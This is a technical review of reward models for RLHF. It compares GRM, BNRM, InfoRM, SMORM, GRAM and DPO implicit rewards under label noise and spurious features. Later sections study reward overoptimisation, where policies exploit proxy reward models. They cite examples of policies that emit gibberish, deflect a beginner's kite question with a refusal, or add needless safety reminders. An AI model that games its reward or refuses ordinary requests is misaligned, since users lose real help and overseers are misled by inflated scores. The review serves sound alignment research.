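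The results with flipped labels support part of Yang and colleagues' claim about noise. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, GRM's advantage grew on all four tests with 40,000 pairs but shrank on three of them with 400,000. This fits the theory that random flips do the most harm in small datasets. The growth on RewardBench is the least reliable of these results, because the ordinary model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 75.0% to 53.0%, and accuracy in that category varies widely between runs.

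With a quarter of the labels flipped, the ordinary model on the older Gemma scored 61.5% on HHH-Alignment after training on 40,000 pairs, and GRM scored 76.0%. With 400,000 pairs, they scored 73.3% and 83.3%. GRM scored 79.8% with correct labels, and wrong labels are unlikely to have raised that to 83.3%. The scores for flipped and correct labels probably come from different training set-ups, so they should not be compared.

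Zhang and colleagues report a much less favourable result for GRM. They trained it on 40,000 pairs with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the text-generation loss. Its average RewardBench score ranged from about 45% to 65%, always below the ordinary model's. They conclude that learning to predict text conflicts with learning to score.

This test provides little evidence about GRM at its recommended setting. Three of the four weights are at or above the level at which Yang and colleagues had found a decline. In GRM's own formula, a weight of 1 would remove the reward loss and a weight of 10 would reverse its sign, so Zhang and colleagues must have combined the losses differently. Their result at 0.01 is also inconsistent with the GRM scores elsewhere in their paper, which are higher than the ordinary model's. The test does confirm that developers need to choose the weight carefully.

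RM-Bench comes close to isolating spurious features, though none of these tests does so fully. The wrong answer is longer and better formatted in its hard pairs, and the right answer is in its easy pairs. Duan and colleagues tested reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs. The ordinary model chose correctly in 33.6% of the hard pairs and 76.4% of the easy ones, compared with 32.0% and 78.6% for GRM. Both models usually preferred the longer, better-formatted answer in the hard pairs, even though it was wrong, and GRM did so slightly more often. A weaker preference for length and formatting therefore does not explain GRM's improved accuracy on HHH-Alignment.

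### Later methods on the same tests

Several methods without a text-generation loss do better than GRM, at least on the older Gemma, which suggests that preserving the ability to write text is not essential.

*InfoRM* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach to GRM. It puts an information bottleneck between the backbone and the score. The bottleneck is a compressed representation trained to keep whatever helps predict preferences and discard everything else. This can remove details that help only to memorise the training answers, but training does not push the bottleneck to remove a cue such as length if that cue predicts the labels.

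Duan and colleagues call their own method the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM). It replaces the linear head with 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Each θ measures how strongly one factor is present, and the backbone computes it from the prompt and answer. Each Φ is a weight shared by all answers. The model represents both as probability distributions and samples from them during training. A penalty discourages these distributions from moving away from a prior concentrated near zero. This is meant to explain each answer with a few factors and shrink the weights of misleading factors towards zero.

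The penalty may matter less than the shape of the head. When Duan and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker, the RewardBench average after training on 40,000 pairs was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% at the default setting. Like the bottleneck, the method uses no information about which factors are misleading, so a factor for length can keep its weight.

Zhang and colleagues train the backbone on a different additional task, predicting ratings of individual answers for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their model, SMORM, has one head for this task and another that learns from preference pairs. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings, and only the preference head is needed to score answers after training. The ratings are meant to make the hidden states represent several aspects of quality, so that the preference head has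 more information than which answer won.

The table puts these methods beside GRM on Gemma 2B, with accuracy after 400,000 pairs and then 40,000.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 | 70.8 / 66.8 |
| SMORM | 76.0 / 72.9 | 83.2 / 77.4 | 73.4 / 73.0 | 72.8 / 71.0 |
| InfoRM | 76.2 / 71.6 | 85.4 / 83.9 | 74.6 / 71.4 | 72.7 / 71.2 |
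| BNRM | 77.0 / 74.2 | 86.4 / 83.6 | 76.1 / 75.2 | 73.2 / 72.5 |
| BNRM with GRM's SFT loss | 76.6 / 74.1 | 84.6 / 82.4 | 76.9 / 75.1 | 71.3 / 71.8 |

InfoRM and BNRM beat GRM on HHH-Alignment by about 5 to 7 points without keeping a language head. Adding the text-generation loss to BNRM brought no consistent improvement. So the loss is not necessary for gains of this size, and any benefit it has seems to overlap with that of a more constrained head. But the ranking changes with the backbone. On Gemma 2 2B with 400,000 pairs, GRM and BNRM both scored 88.2% on HHH-Alignment, while InfoRM scored 85.4%, below the ordinary model.

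BNRM and GRM also score similarly when some labels are wrong. With 25% of labels flipped and 40,000 pairs, BNRM on the older Gemma scored 71.8% on Unified-Feedback and 78.3% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 71.1% and 76.0% for GRM. With 400,000 pairs, BNRM scored higher than GRM on HHH-Alignment (84.7% to 83.3%) but lower on Unified-Feedback (74.4% to 75.3%). BNRM stands out when there is very little data. Duan and colleagues found that BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched the RewardBench score of an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

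They also argue that BNRM reduces the preference for length. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.488 with the ordinary model to 0.123 with BNRM. But accuracy on those pairs rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, so the model still usually picked the wrong answer. Almost all of its 3.1-point overall gain on RM-Bench came from the safety questions.

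The comparison between SMORM and GRM is not quite equal, because SMORM learns from extra data. For the HHH-Alignment test, Zhang and colleagues gave it about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2. With 400,000 preference pairs, they list 83.2% for SMORM and 79.6% for GRM, the next best method. With 40,000 pairs, they list 77.4% for SMORM and 75.1% for GRM, but the GRM paper reports 78.7% for GRM, which would put GRM ahead.

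Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test of the idea by training both models on the same answers and varying only the labels. They used UltraFeedback and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and turned the ratings into preference pairs for the ordinary model. SMORM averaged 56.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary model. Richer labels therefore seem to help, although both models did badly, scoring below 50% on three of the four categories.

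### When the reward model ignores the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify a cause of poor transfer that can arise even when a reward model's features are undamaged. Most training answers appear with only one prompt, so the model can often tell the chosen answer from the rejected one without considering the prompt. When they gave QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, the same answers with different prompts from the dataset, the gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

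They split each score gap into a part that depends only on the two answers and a part that depends on the prompt as well. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average over prompts of σ(score gap − g) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced these answers. Suppose three equally plausible prompts give gaps of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Then g is 2.0, because subtracting it leaves gaps of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which favour neither answer on average. If the first prompt is the real one, only 0.5 of its 2.5 gap comes from the prompt. A simple search finds g without training another model.

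At each training step, the method updates the reward model on the pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for later. One test used a dataset in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. The shorter answer won in many of the pairs with small gaps, so the model was trained on more evidence against using length. In this test, the method raised the RewardBench average of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.6% to 55.8%.

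In another test, they took existing pairs, added an instruction to the prompt to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and reversed the preference to match the instruction. An ordinary model trained on a mixture of the original and altered pairs scored 46.4%, down from 52.0% with the original pairs alone. Their method scored 51.6%.

On 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a public mixture of preference datasets, the method raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% with Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% with Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial pairs to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. All these scores are averages over three seeds, unlike the GRM scores. However, the 72% baseline is low. FsfairX reached 84.7% with the same Llama backbone and more data, so part of the improvement may only make up for that weak start. The results also can't be compared directly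 with those of the methods tested on Unified-Feedback, because the training data differ. All these papers use the original RewardBench, and none of the comparisons above shows how GRM would do against a matched ordinary model on RewardBench 2.

Wrong labels could be a particular problem for this method. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced a pair of answers, the prompt-free gap equals the whole gap, and the method concentrates on pairs that the model has not yet learned to rank as labelled. These include hard pairs with correct labels and pairs with wrong labels. Mao and colleagues' main experiments do not include randomly flipped labels, so they do not test whether the method learns mistakes faster than ordinary training does.

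## Reward models that judge through the language head

GRM keeps the language head during training but computes its score with a separate reward head. Two other designs use only the language head. A generative reward model is prompted with a question about the answers and generates its judgement as text, for instance by naming the better one. An implicit reward model, the kind that DPO trains, scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model. If keeping the language head were enough to make a reward model generalise, both designs should do well on unfamiliar data.

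### A verdict as a linear score

*GRAM*, which despite its name is unrelated to GRM, describes a simple generative reward model. The input contains an instruction, the prompt and two answers labelled A and B, and the model predicts the next token. When A is the chosen answer, the loss is

loss = −log π(A | instruction, prompt, both answers)

The language head computes a number for each token, called a logit, by multiplying the last hidden state h by that token's list of weights. Write u_A and u_B for the lists belonging to "A" and "B". If the model puts practically all its probability on these two tokens, then

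P(A) = σ(u_A · h − u_B · h) = σ((u_A − u_B) · h)

The verdict therefore depends on a linear function of a hidden state, as in an ordinary reward model, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with two logits in place of two scores. But the weights u_A − u_B come from earlier training rather than random initialisation, so a generative reward model should avoid much of the feature distortion that theory predicts for a new head. It also takes both answers as input and can compare them directly, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately.

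GRAM scores a single answer by generating a reference answer and comparing the two. It makes the comparison in both orders and averages the results, because language models often favour an answer for its position.

### Training on unlabelled answers first

GRAM's training has two stages. In the first, the model reads a prompt and learns to write two answers to it, one after the other, with no label to say which is better:

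loss = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

In the second stage, the model learns verdicts from labelled pairs. The text-generation loss ends before this stage, so unlike GRM's loss, it does not constrain the features while the model learns preferences.

GRAM also uses label smoothing. If ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong and d is the gap between the two logits, the smoothed loss works out as

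smoothed loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second penalises large gaps, so *GRAM* presents label smoothing as a regularised ranking loss that links generative and ordinary reward models. The algebra is correct, but it applies equally to a reward head. The formula is ordinary label smoothing, rearranged using the identity log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d.

Smoothing with ε at 0.1 raised the RewardBench average of a 3-billion-parameter GRAM from 82.1% to 83.6%. The unlabelled stage seems to matter more, since removing it lowered performance by 3.9 points in a separate test. Removing only the part that predicts the second answer from the first lowered it by 1.9 points. A version trained without preference labels still ranked answers comparably well, so much of the ability to judge must have come from the backbone, an instruction-trained Llama model.

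### Verdicts and scores on the same data

GRAM compares ordinary and generative reward models trained on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. One of the ordinary models also used GRM's SFT loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone first and the 3-billion-parameter one second.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
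| Ordinary | 69.3 / 68.3 | 74.1 / 72.8 | 76.0 / 76.1 |
| Ordinary with GRM's SFT loss | 72.7 / 65.6 | 77.4 / 71.2 | 79.7 / 72.4 |
| Generative | 66.8 / 65.3 | 80.0 / 78.8 | 80.3 / 77.2 |
| GRAM | 70.4 / 70.6 | 85.1 / 83.6 | 85.4 / 81.9 |

The plain generative model was less accurate than the ordinary one on new pairs from the training source, but scored about 6 points higher on RewardBench. An earlier trial found the same trade-off with both 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. *GRAM* suggests that the ranking loss lets an ordinary model overfit easily, and that reading an instruction and two answers makes the task harder in a useful way. The experiment doesn't test this against the simpler explanation that seeing both answers helps.

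The table also includes another team's test of GRM's loss. The loss raised all three scores by more than 3 points on the larger backbone but lowered all three on the smaller one. The lower scores may be due to poor tuning, since too large a weight on the SFT term is known to do harm and the published settings don't include the weight used.

GRAM adapted well to a new task with few labels. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. But GRAM had already trained on 400,000 general preference pairs, so only the summary labels were scarce.

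A second test, closer to real scarcity, used 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and varied the 100,000 unlabelled answer pairs that the model trained on first. Accuracy was 56.5% with no unlabelled stage, 67.4% when the unlabelled answers included no summaries, 71.6% with a general mixture and 74.7% with summaries only. More than half of the largest gain came from text unrelated to the task, and the rest from text that resembled it. Yang and colleagues' experiment with generic text on 40,000 pairs found a similar result for GRM.

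### Judges that reason first

Many newer generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first used prompting, then supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and more recently reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and generative reward models on about 40,000 comparisons by human annotators, many of them specialists. The ordinary models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried to train a generative model from it by reinforcement learning but failed, and concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it responds. They then switched to a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Llama family. GRAM succeeded without a reasoning model, so the requirement probably applies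 to using reinforcement learning to train models to write critiques, not to generative reward models in general.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary model first and the generative one second. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. The last row uses HelpSteer2, an earlier and smaller dataset.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench |
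|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 / 82.7 | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 68.9 / 75.1 |
| English part | 79.9 / 82.8 | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 73.7 / 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 / 84.2 | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 69.4 / 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 / 81.7 | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 68.6 / 72.0 |

The generative models' advantage on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. On chat they did no better, and scored up to 9 points lower. Their accuracy on mathematics hardly depended on which preference data they were trained on, which suggests that it came from the reasoning model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the language head itself helps.

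Reasoning also did not remove the preference for long, well-formatted answers. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the longer, better-formatted one, the ordinary model trained on the multilingual part scored 80.0% and the generative one 75.1%. The training data had a larger effect. The ordinary model trained on the English part picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. With the same backbone, the ordinary model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

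Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that one judgement takes over 100 times as much as a score from an ordinary reward model, and *CAMEL* (2026) notes that the amount grows with every token the judge generates. Averaging 32 judgements raised the best JudgeBench result from 75.1% to 78.6%, but took 32 times as much computation as a single judgement.

Comparisons from 2026 broadly agree with GRAM's when both kinds of model are trained on the same data. *RRC* (2026) trained a generative and an ordinary reward model on the same labels with a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, and the generative model was significantly better at ranking answers. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the ordinary model again fitted the training distribution better and generalised less well. The best model out of distribution was a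 hybrid that writes out its reasoning before a reward head produces the score. It reached 82.8% on RM-Bench. So a model with a reward head can generalise well if the head has useful reasoning to score.

A judge that has not been trained on preferences has no clear advantage over an ordinary reward model, even when the judge is much larger. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a prompted 235-billion-parameter model scored 69.8%, while the best ordinary reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.0%. The ordinary model's rankings were also far more consistent, at 58.0% against 16.3%.

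No published study appears to have compared verdicts with reward heads at different rates of label noise. Wu corrupted labels only for Bradley–Terry reward models. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 20% and 40% of labels, but tests standard reward models and DPO-style training. A one-token verdict uses the same loss as a reward head, so there is no mathematical reason to expect it to be more robust to label noise. A generative model might still do better with a small, noisy set of labels, because it starts with some ability to judge and has less to learn from them.

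### The implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward also comes from the language head, but it depends on the probability of every token in the answer. Earlier work found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than models with a reward head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the cause of this gap.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This counters the suggestion that its task is harder because it must learn both. The model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, so correct answers that begin with a total probability of one in a billion can remain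 almost impossible to generate.

They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking a route is easier than finding one. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters generated no valid routes, but it told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a model with a reward head.

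Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend on the particular words of an answer. Suppose the answers to a prompt are single tokens, and the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each and "no" and "never" 0.1 each. In the one training pair, "yes" beats "no". With the hidden states fixed, a DPO step raises the logit of "yes" by some small amount s and lowers that of "no" by s. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the log-probabilities change as follows:

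- "yes" rises by 0.7s and "no" falls by 1.3s;
- "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.3s.

The model has not learned whether "sure" is better than "never", and it has lowered the reward of "sure" even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "yes". With a reward head, training on the same pair raises the score of any answer whose hidden state is closer to that of "yes" than of "no". If the backbone represents "sure" much like "yes", the preference for "yes" extends to "sure".

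The formal theorem assumes that

- the hidden states stay fixed, so only the reward head or the language head learns;
- every training answer is a single token, and so is every test answer;
- no test answer appears in the training data;
- both models are able to fit the training pairs perfectly.

If the implicit model is trained by gradient descent with a small enough step, it then scores exactly 50% on the test pairs, however long it trains, because the rewards of any two unseen answers remain tied. The reward head eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the direction in the hidden states that keeps the training pairs furthest apart. The reward head's success therefore depends on how well the hidden states are organised. The theorem holds those states fixed, which rules out feature distortion, so it can't be used to estimate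 how much a reward head would lose if it damaged its backbone.

### New words and new subjects

In their experiments, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights. They first trained small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Models with a reward head and models with an implicit reward both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On new wordings, the reward-head models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward models were only about 2% accurate.

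The score of 2% is far below the theorem's 50%, probably because of the wordings chosen. Half of the rejected wordings in training began with "My judgement", and every reworded agreement began with "My response would be". A model that had learned to make "My" less probable as an opening would penalise the answers it should prefer. Razin and colleagues describe this kind of reliance on words, but other wordings could have given a much less extreme result.

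The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds. It included a generative variant, which is shown one answer and asked whether it is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Reward head | "Yes" probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
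| 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs | New pairs, same source | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| 1,000 mathematics pairs | New pairs, same source | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards do worse than reward heads when the wording changes and as well or better when the subject changes. The clearest result is on new UltraFeedback pairs, where the implicit reward scored almost 11 points lower, which they attribute to the new answers using different words from the training answers. Paraphrasing the answers with GPT-4.1 did not widen the gap, as both models lost about 6.5 points. Translating them into French or Spanish narrowed it, because the reward head lost 9 to 11 points and the implicit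 reward only about 3.

Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a model can score well from formatting alone. The implicit reward's advantage in mathematics came entirely from these questions (73.7% against 51.3%). On another set of mathematics problems, the two kinds of model scored about the same. The RewardBench questions also produced the reward head's largest advantage, 98.8% against 51.5%, after training on mathematics. The implicit reward's advantage on code is more convincing, since it appeared with both training sets, by 8 and 14 points.

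### What this means for a model with two heads

The two lines of work are compatible, because a verdict and an implicit reward use the language head in different ways. The model computes a verdict from the hidden state at one position, after processing the whole answer and a question about it. Razin and colleagues show that training on a verdict, like training a reward head, affects other answers mainly through the similarity of their hidden states. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it depends on the answer's wording. Keeping the language head therefore does not ensure that a reward model generalises.

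GRM's score comes from its reward head, so it doesn't depend directly on token probabilities. Razin and colleagues' theorem shows why that head needs well-organised hidden states, but it doesn't show whether GRM's text-generation loss keeps them well organised.

Comparing the reward head with the "Yes" probability helps test the claim that a new head damages the backbone. Both models used the same backbones and training pairs and scored one answer at a time, but only one added a new head. After training on UltraFeedback, they performed almost equally well on reworded answers and on new subjects. Either any damage from the new head was too small to detect, or something else offset it, such as the different losses the two models used. After training on mathematics, the "Yes" probability did better by about 6 points on new subjects and worse by 7 on RewardBench mathematics. These results suggest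 that the plain generative model trained on Unified-Feedback owed much of its advantage to having both answers as input, although it was also trained on 200 times as many pairs.

Reliance on particular words might also help explain why GRM's SFT version beat its DPO versions with 40,000 pairs. The DPO loss trains the backbone to tell chosen from rejected answers by their tokens. In a small dataset, many words appear more often in one group than the other by chance, and the shared backbone could pass this information on to the reward head. The SFT loss never contrasts the two answers, so it puts less pressure on the backbone to pick out those words. Puri and Prakash's results confirm that DPO can change hidden states considerably.

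This explanation has two difficulties. The DPO version without a reference model came close to the SFT version on most tests, although it depends on tokens just as much, and Razin and colleagues found that removing the reference did not fix the weakness of implicit rewards. The DPO loss may also simply be a weaker regulariser. At the start of training, with the same α and β, the version with a reference raises the chosen answer's log-probability half as strongly as the SFT loss and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, so its overall pull towards ordinary text is close to zero. Testing GRM's versions on paraphrased answers would help separate the explanations. If the DPO versions learn words that are linked to preference only by chance, paraphrasing should reduce their accuracy more than the SFT version's.

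## What happens when a policy is optimised against these reward models

Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates, so a flaw that barely affects benchmark accuracy can appear in most of the selected answers. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw that earns it a top score from the reward model. About 1% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But if a policy writes 405 answers to a prompt and the reward model is used to pick the best, there is an 87% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed answer will then be selected.

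### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling optimises harder as n grows. Researchers usually express this pressure as the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. To derive the formula, rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has probability density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, and the average of log u over them is −1/n, so

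KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula gives 0 for one answer, 3.2 for 64 and 5.0 for 405.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this common formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every answer's probability is far below 1/n², which for n = 405 is about one in 164,000. Long answers easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. The error affects the horizontal axis of a best-of-n graph, so two reward models can still be compared at the same n.

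### PPO and the gold referee

Best-of-n can return only answers that the original policy sometimes generates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the answers that scored better than expected more probable. PPO limits the size of each update, which keeps training stable, but over many updates the policy can come to generate text that it would almost never have produced originally.

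Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Most of the experiments below judge the policy with a gold reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The reward model under test is called the "proxy".

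### The GRM experiments

Yang and colleagues used a gold model, built on Mistral 7B and trained on all of Unified-Feedback, to relabel 20,000 pairs from that collection. They then trained proxies on the new labels, with Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B as backbones. The policy was always Gemma 2B. For best-of-n, it generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts.

The gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, or about 150 answers per prompt, while GRM's kept rising. With the 7B proxies, GRM's average gold score ended about 1.5 above its starting point, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. If the gold scores behave like Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 1.5 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 82% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 means about 62%.

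The differences were larger with PPO. Yang and colleagues trained the policy for one pass over the 20,000 prompts with the KL coefficient set to zero. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, but GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score.

GPT-4o also compared the policy trained against GRM with the one trained against the ordinary reward model, on 100 random prompts. With the Gemma proxies, it preferred the GRM policy on 68 prompts and the other on 27. With the Mistral proxies, the split was 73 to 21. Margins this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the losing policy had been overoptimised, so the comparison does not show whether training against GRM improved the original policy, or by how much.

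The label-smoothing baseline may show how much the results vary between runs. With the Mistral proxies, its gold score fell rapidly under both best-of-n and PPO, and it did worse than the other baselines. If the code matches the paper's faulty label-smoothing formula, this baseline was in effect a second run of the ordinary reward model, and it did much worse than the first. The published curves don't show the range across random seeds.

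### How the policies failed

Yang and colleagues print the PPO policies' answers to three prompts, which they presumably chose to illustrate the failures. In one, a beginner asks how to get a simple kite into the air:

- The policy trained against the ordinary reward model described the conversation in the third person and suggested that the human do some research.
- The margin-loss policy said it could not give specific instructions and recommended asking at a local park.
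- The policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models wrote a few words and then repeated "pulsa palab" until it ran out of space.
- The policy trained on the ensemble's average score gave a good answer, but on a trivia question it ended by repeating "Selamat".

Taking the lowest of three reward models' scores is meant to be cautious, since an answer then needs a high score from all three. This gives little protection if the models share a mistake, which is likely when they have the same backbone and training data and differ only in their random seeds.

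The readable failures look more like the result of spurious features. Three of the four baseline policies ended their kite answer with a safety reminder, which is easy to write and may have often accompanied preferred answers in the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a similar case where a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

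GRM's policy answered the question, using bold headings and many bullet points. Reward models often overrate that style too, and on RM-Bench GRM was no better than the ordinary model at avoiding this error. The example is therefore good evidence that GRM avoided gibberish and evasion, but not that it stopped rewarding formatting.

### Optimising with wrong labels

Yang and colleagues repeated both experiments with the Gemma proxies after flipping a quarter of the gold model's labels at random. Overoptimisation was more severe than before with most baselines. With GRM, the gold score peaked above 1.0 under both best-of-n and PPO and did not decline markedly afterwards.

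Other experiments confirm that label noise makes ordinary reward models easier to exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing noise and scarcity together. It trained proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, with and without 25% label noise, and used them to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimisation was generally greater with noisy labels and with less data, but there were exceptions. With some proxies, the true reward fell as soon as selection began.

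In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), PPO against a 3-billion-parameter proxy steadily raised the gold score when the labels were clean. With 30% of the labels flipped, the gold score declined late in training and the policy moved further from the original model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that 15% noise lowered the gold scores of every training algorithm tested.

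Wu ran a best-of-n test on the reward models trained with swapped labels, whose accuracy had fallen only slightly at moderate swap rates. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. The reward models under test served as proxies that selected among these answers, and a reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold model. Selecting with the proxy trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and was effectively zero at 50%, but every proxy's own score kept rising as it chose from more answers.

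Wu describes these rising scores as an illusion of optimisation. They are also unavoidable, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 32, even if the numbers are random. A rising proxy score therefore contains no information about quality at any noise level.

The zero gain at 50% is expected, because the labels contain no information. It is a milder failure than the falling gold scores in the PPO experiments. Wu found that this proxy orders answers by length, and the gold model gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. A proxy that reliably chose the longest answer to each prompt should therefore have produced a small gain. Since there was no gain, the proxy's correlation with length may have come mostly from differences between prompts.

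The gold model is one of Wu's own reward models, so it inherits any errors in the original HH-RLHF labels. The test measures how far the corrupted models differ from the uncorrupted one, and is only weak evidence of how good the selected answers were.

### Later tests that include GRM

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the rival SMORM, repeated the GRM experiments with the same gold model and the same Gemma policy. They trained the proxies on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs in one setting and on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset, in another. The test prompts came from Unified-Feedback in both. The table shows how GRM's gold score changed.

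| Test | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rose throughout | Rose throughout |
| Zhang and colleagues, same source | Rose slowly, then levelled off (2B) | Rose quickly, then fell |
| Zhang and colleagues, different source, 2B | Fell as n grew | Rose |
| Zhang and colleagues, different source, 7B | No clear overoptimisation | No clear overoptimisation |

The same-source results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues do not mention relabelling the training pairs with the gold model, so their proxies may have learned from noisier labels, which could explain the conflict. They also had trouble tuning GRM's text-generation loss elsewhere in the paper. GRM's gold score still rose faster under PPO than the ordinary model's before both declined, so GRM seems to have delayed overoptimisation in this test but not prevented it.

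The different-source results are harder to interpret because the gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, and the Skywork80K labels may reflect different standards. A proxy that learned those standards perfectly could still lose gold score as selection grew stronger. With the 7B proxies, neither GRM nor the ordinary model was clearly exploited, so GRM's protection may matter less when the reward model is stronger.

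Zhang and colleagues also tested ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length. With ODIN as the reward model, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO. Removing one known spurious feature evidently leaves others that a policy can exploit.

*GRAM* reports another unfavourable result for GRM's loss. In its PPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, gold scores declined early for the baselines, which included an ordinary reward model with GRM's SFT loss. The policy trained against that model had win rates of 5.3% and 4.1% on two measures, compared with 6.8% and 5.8% for a policy trained against a plain generative reward model.

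### Optimising against the Bayesian reward model

Duan and colleagues tested BNRM, their reward model with non-negative factors, using the same gold model and up to 405 answers per prompt. The proxies were trained on 40,000 pairs. With Gemma 2 2B as the backbone, the ordinary reward model scored its own selections higher than the other two models scored theirs, but its selections got the lowest gold scores and BNRM's got the highest.

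The paper then uses PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against a larger BNRM and tests them on eight standard benchmarks. It reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the untuned policies, but their printed averages do not match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points.

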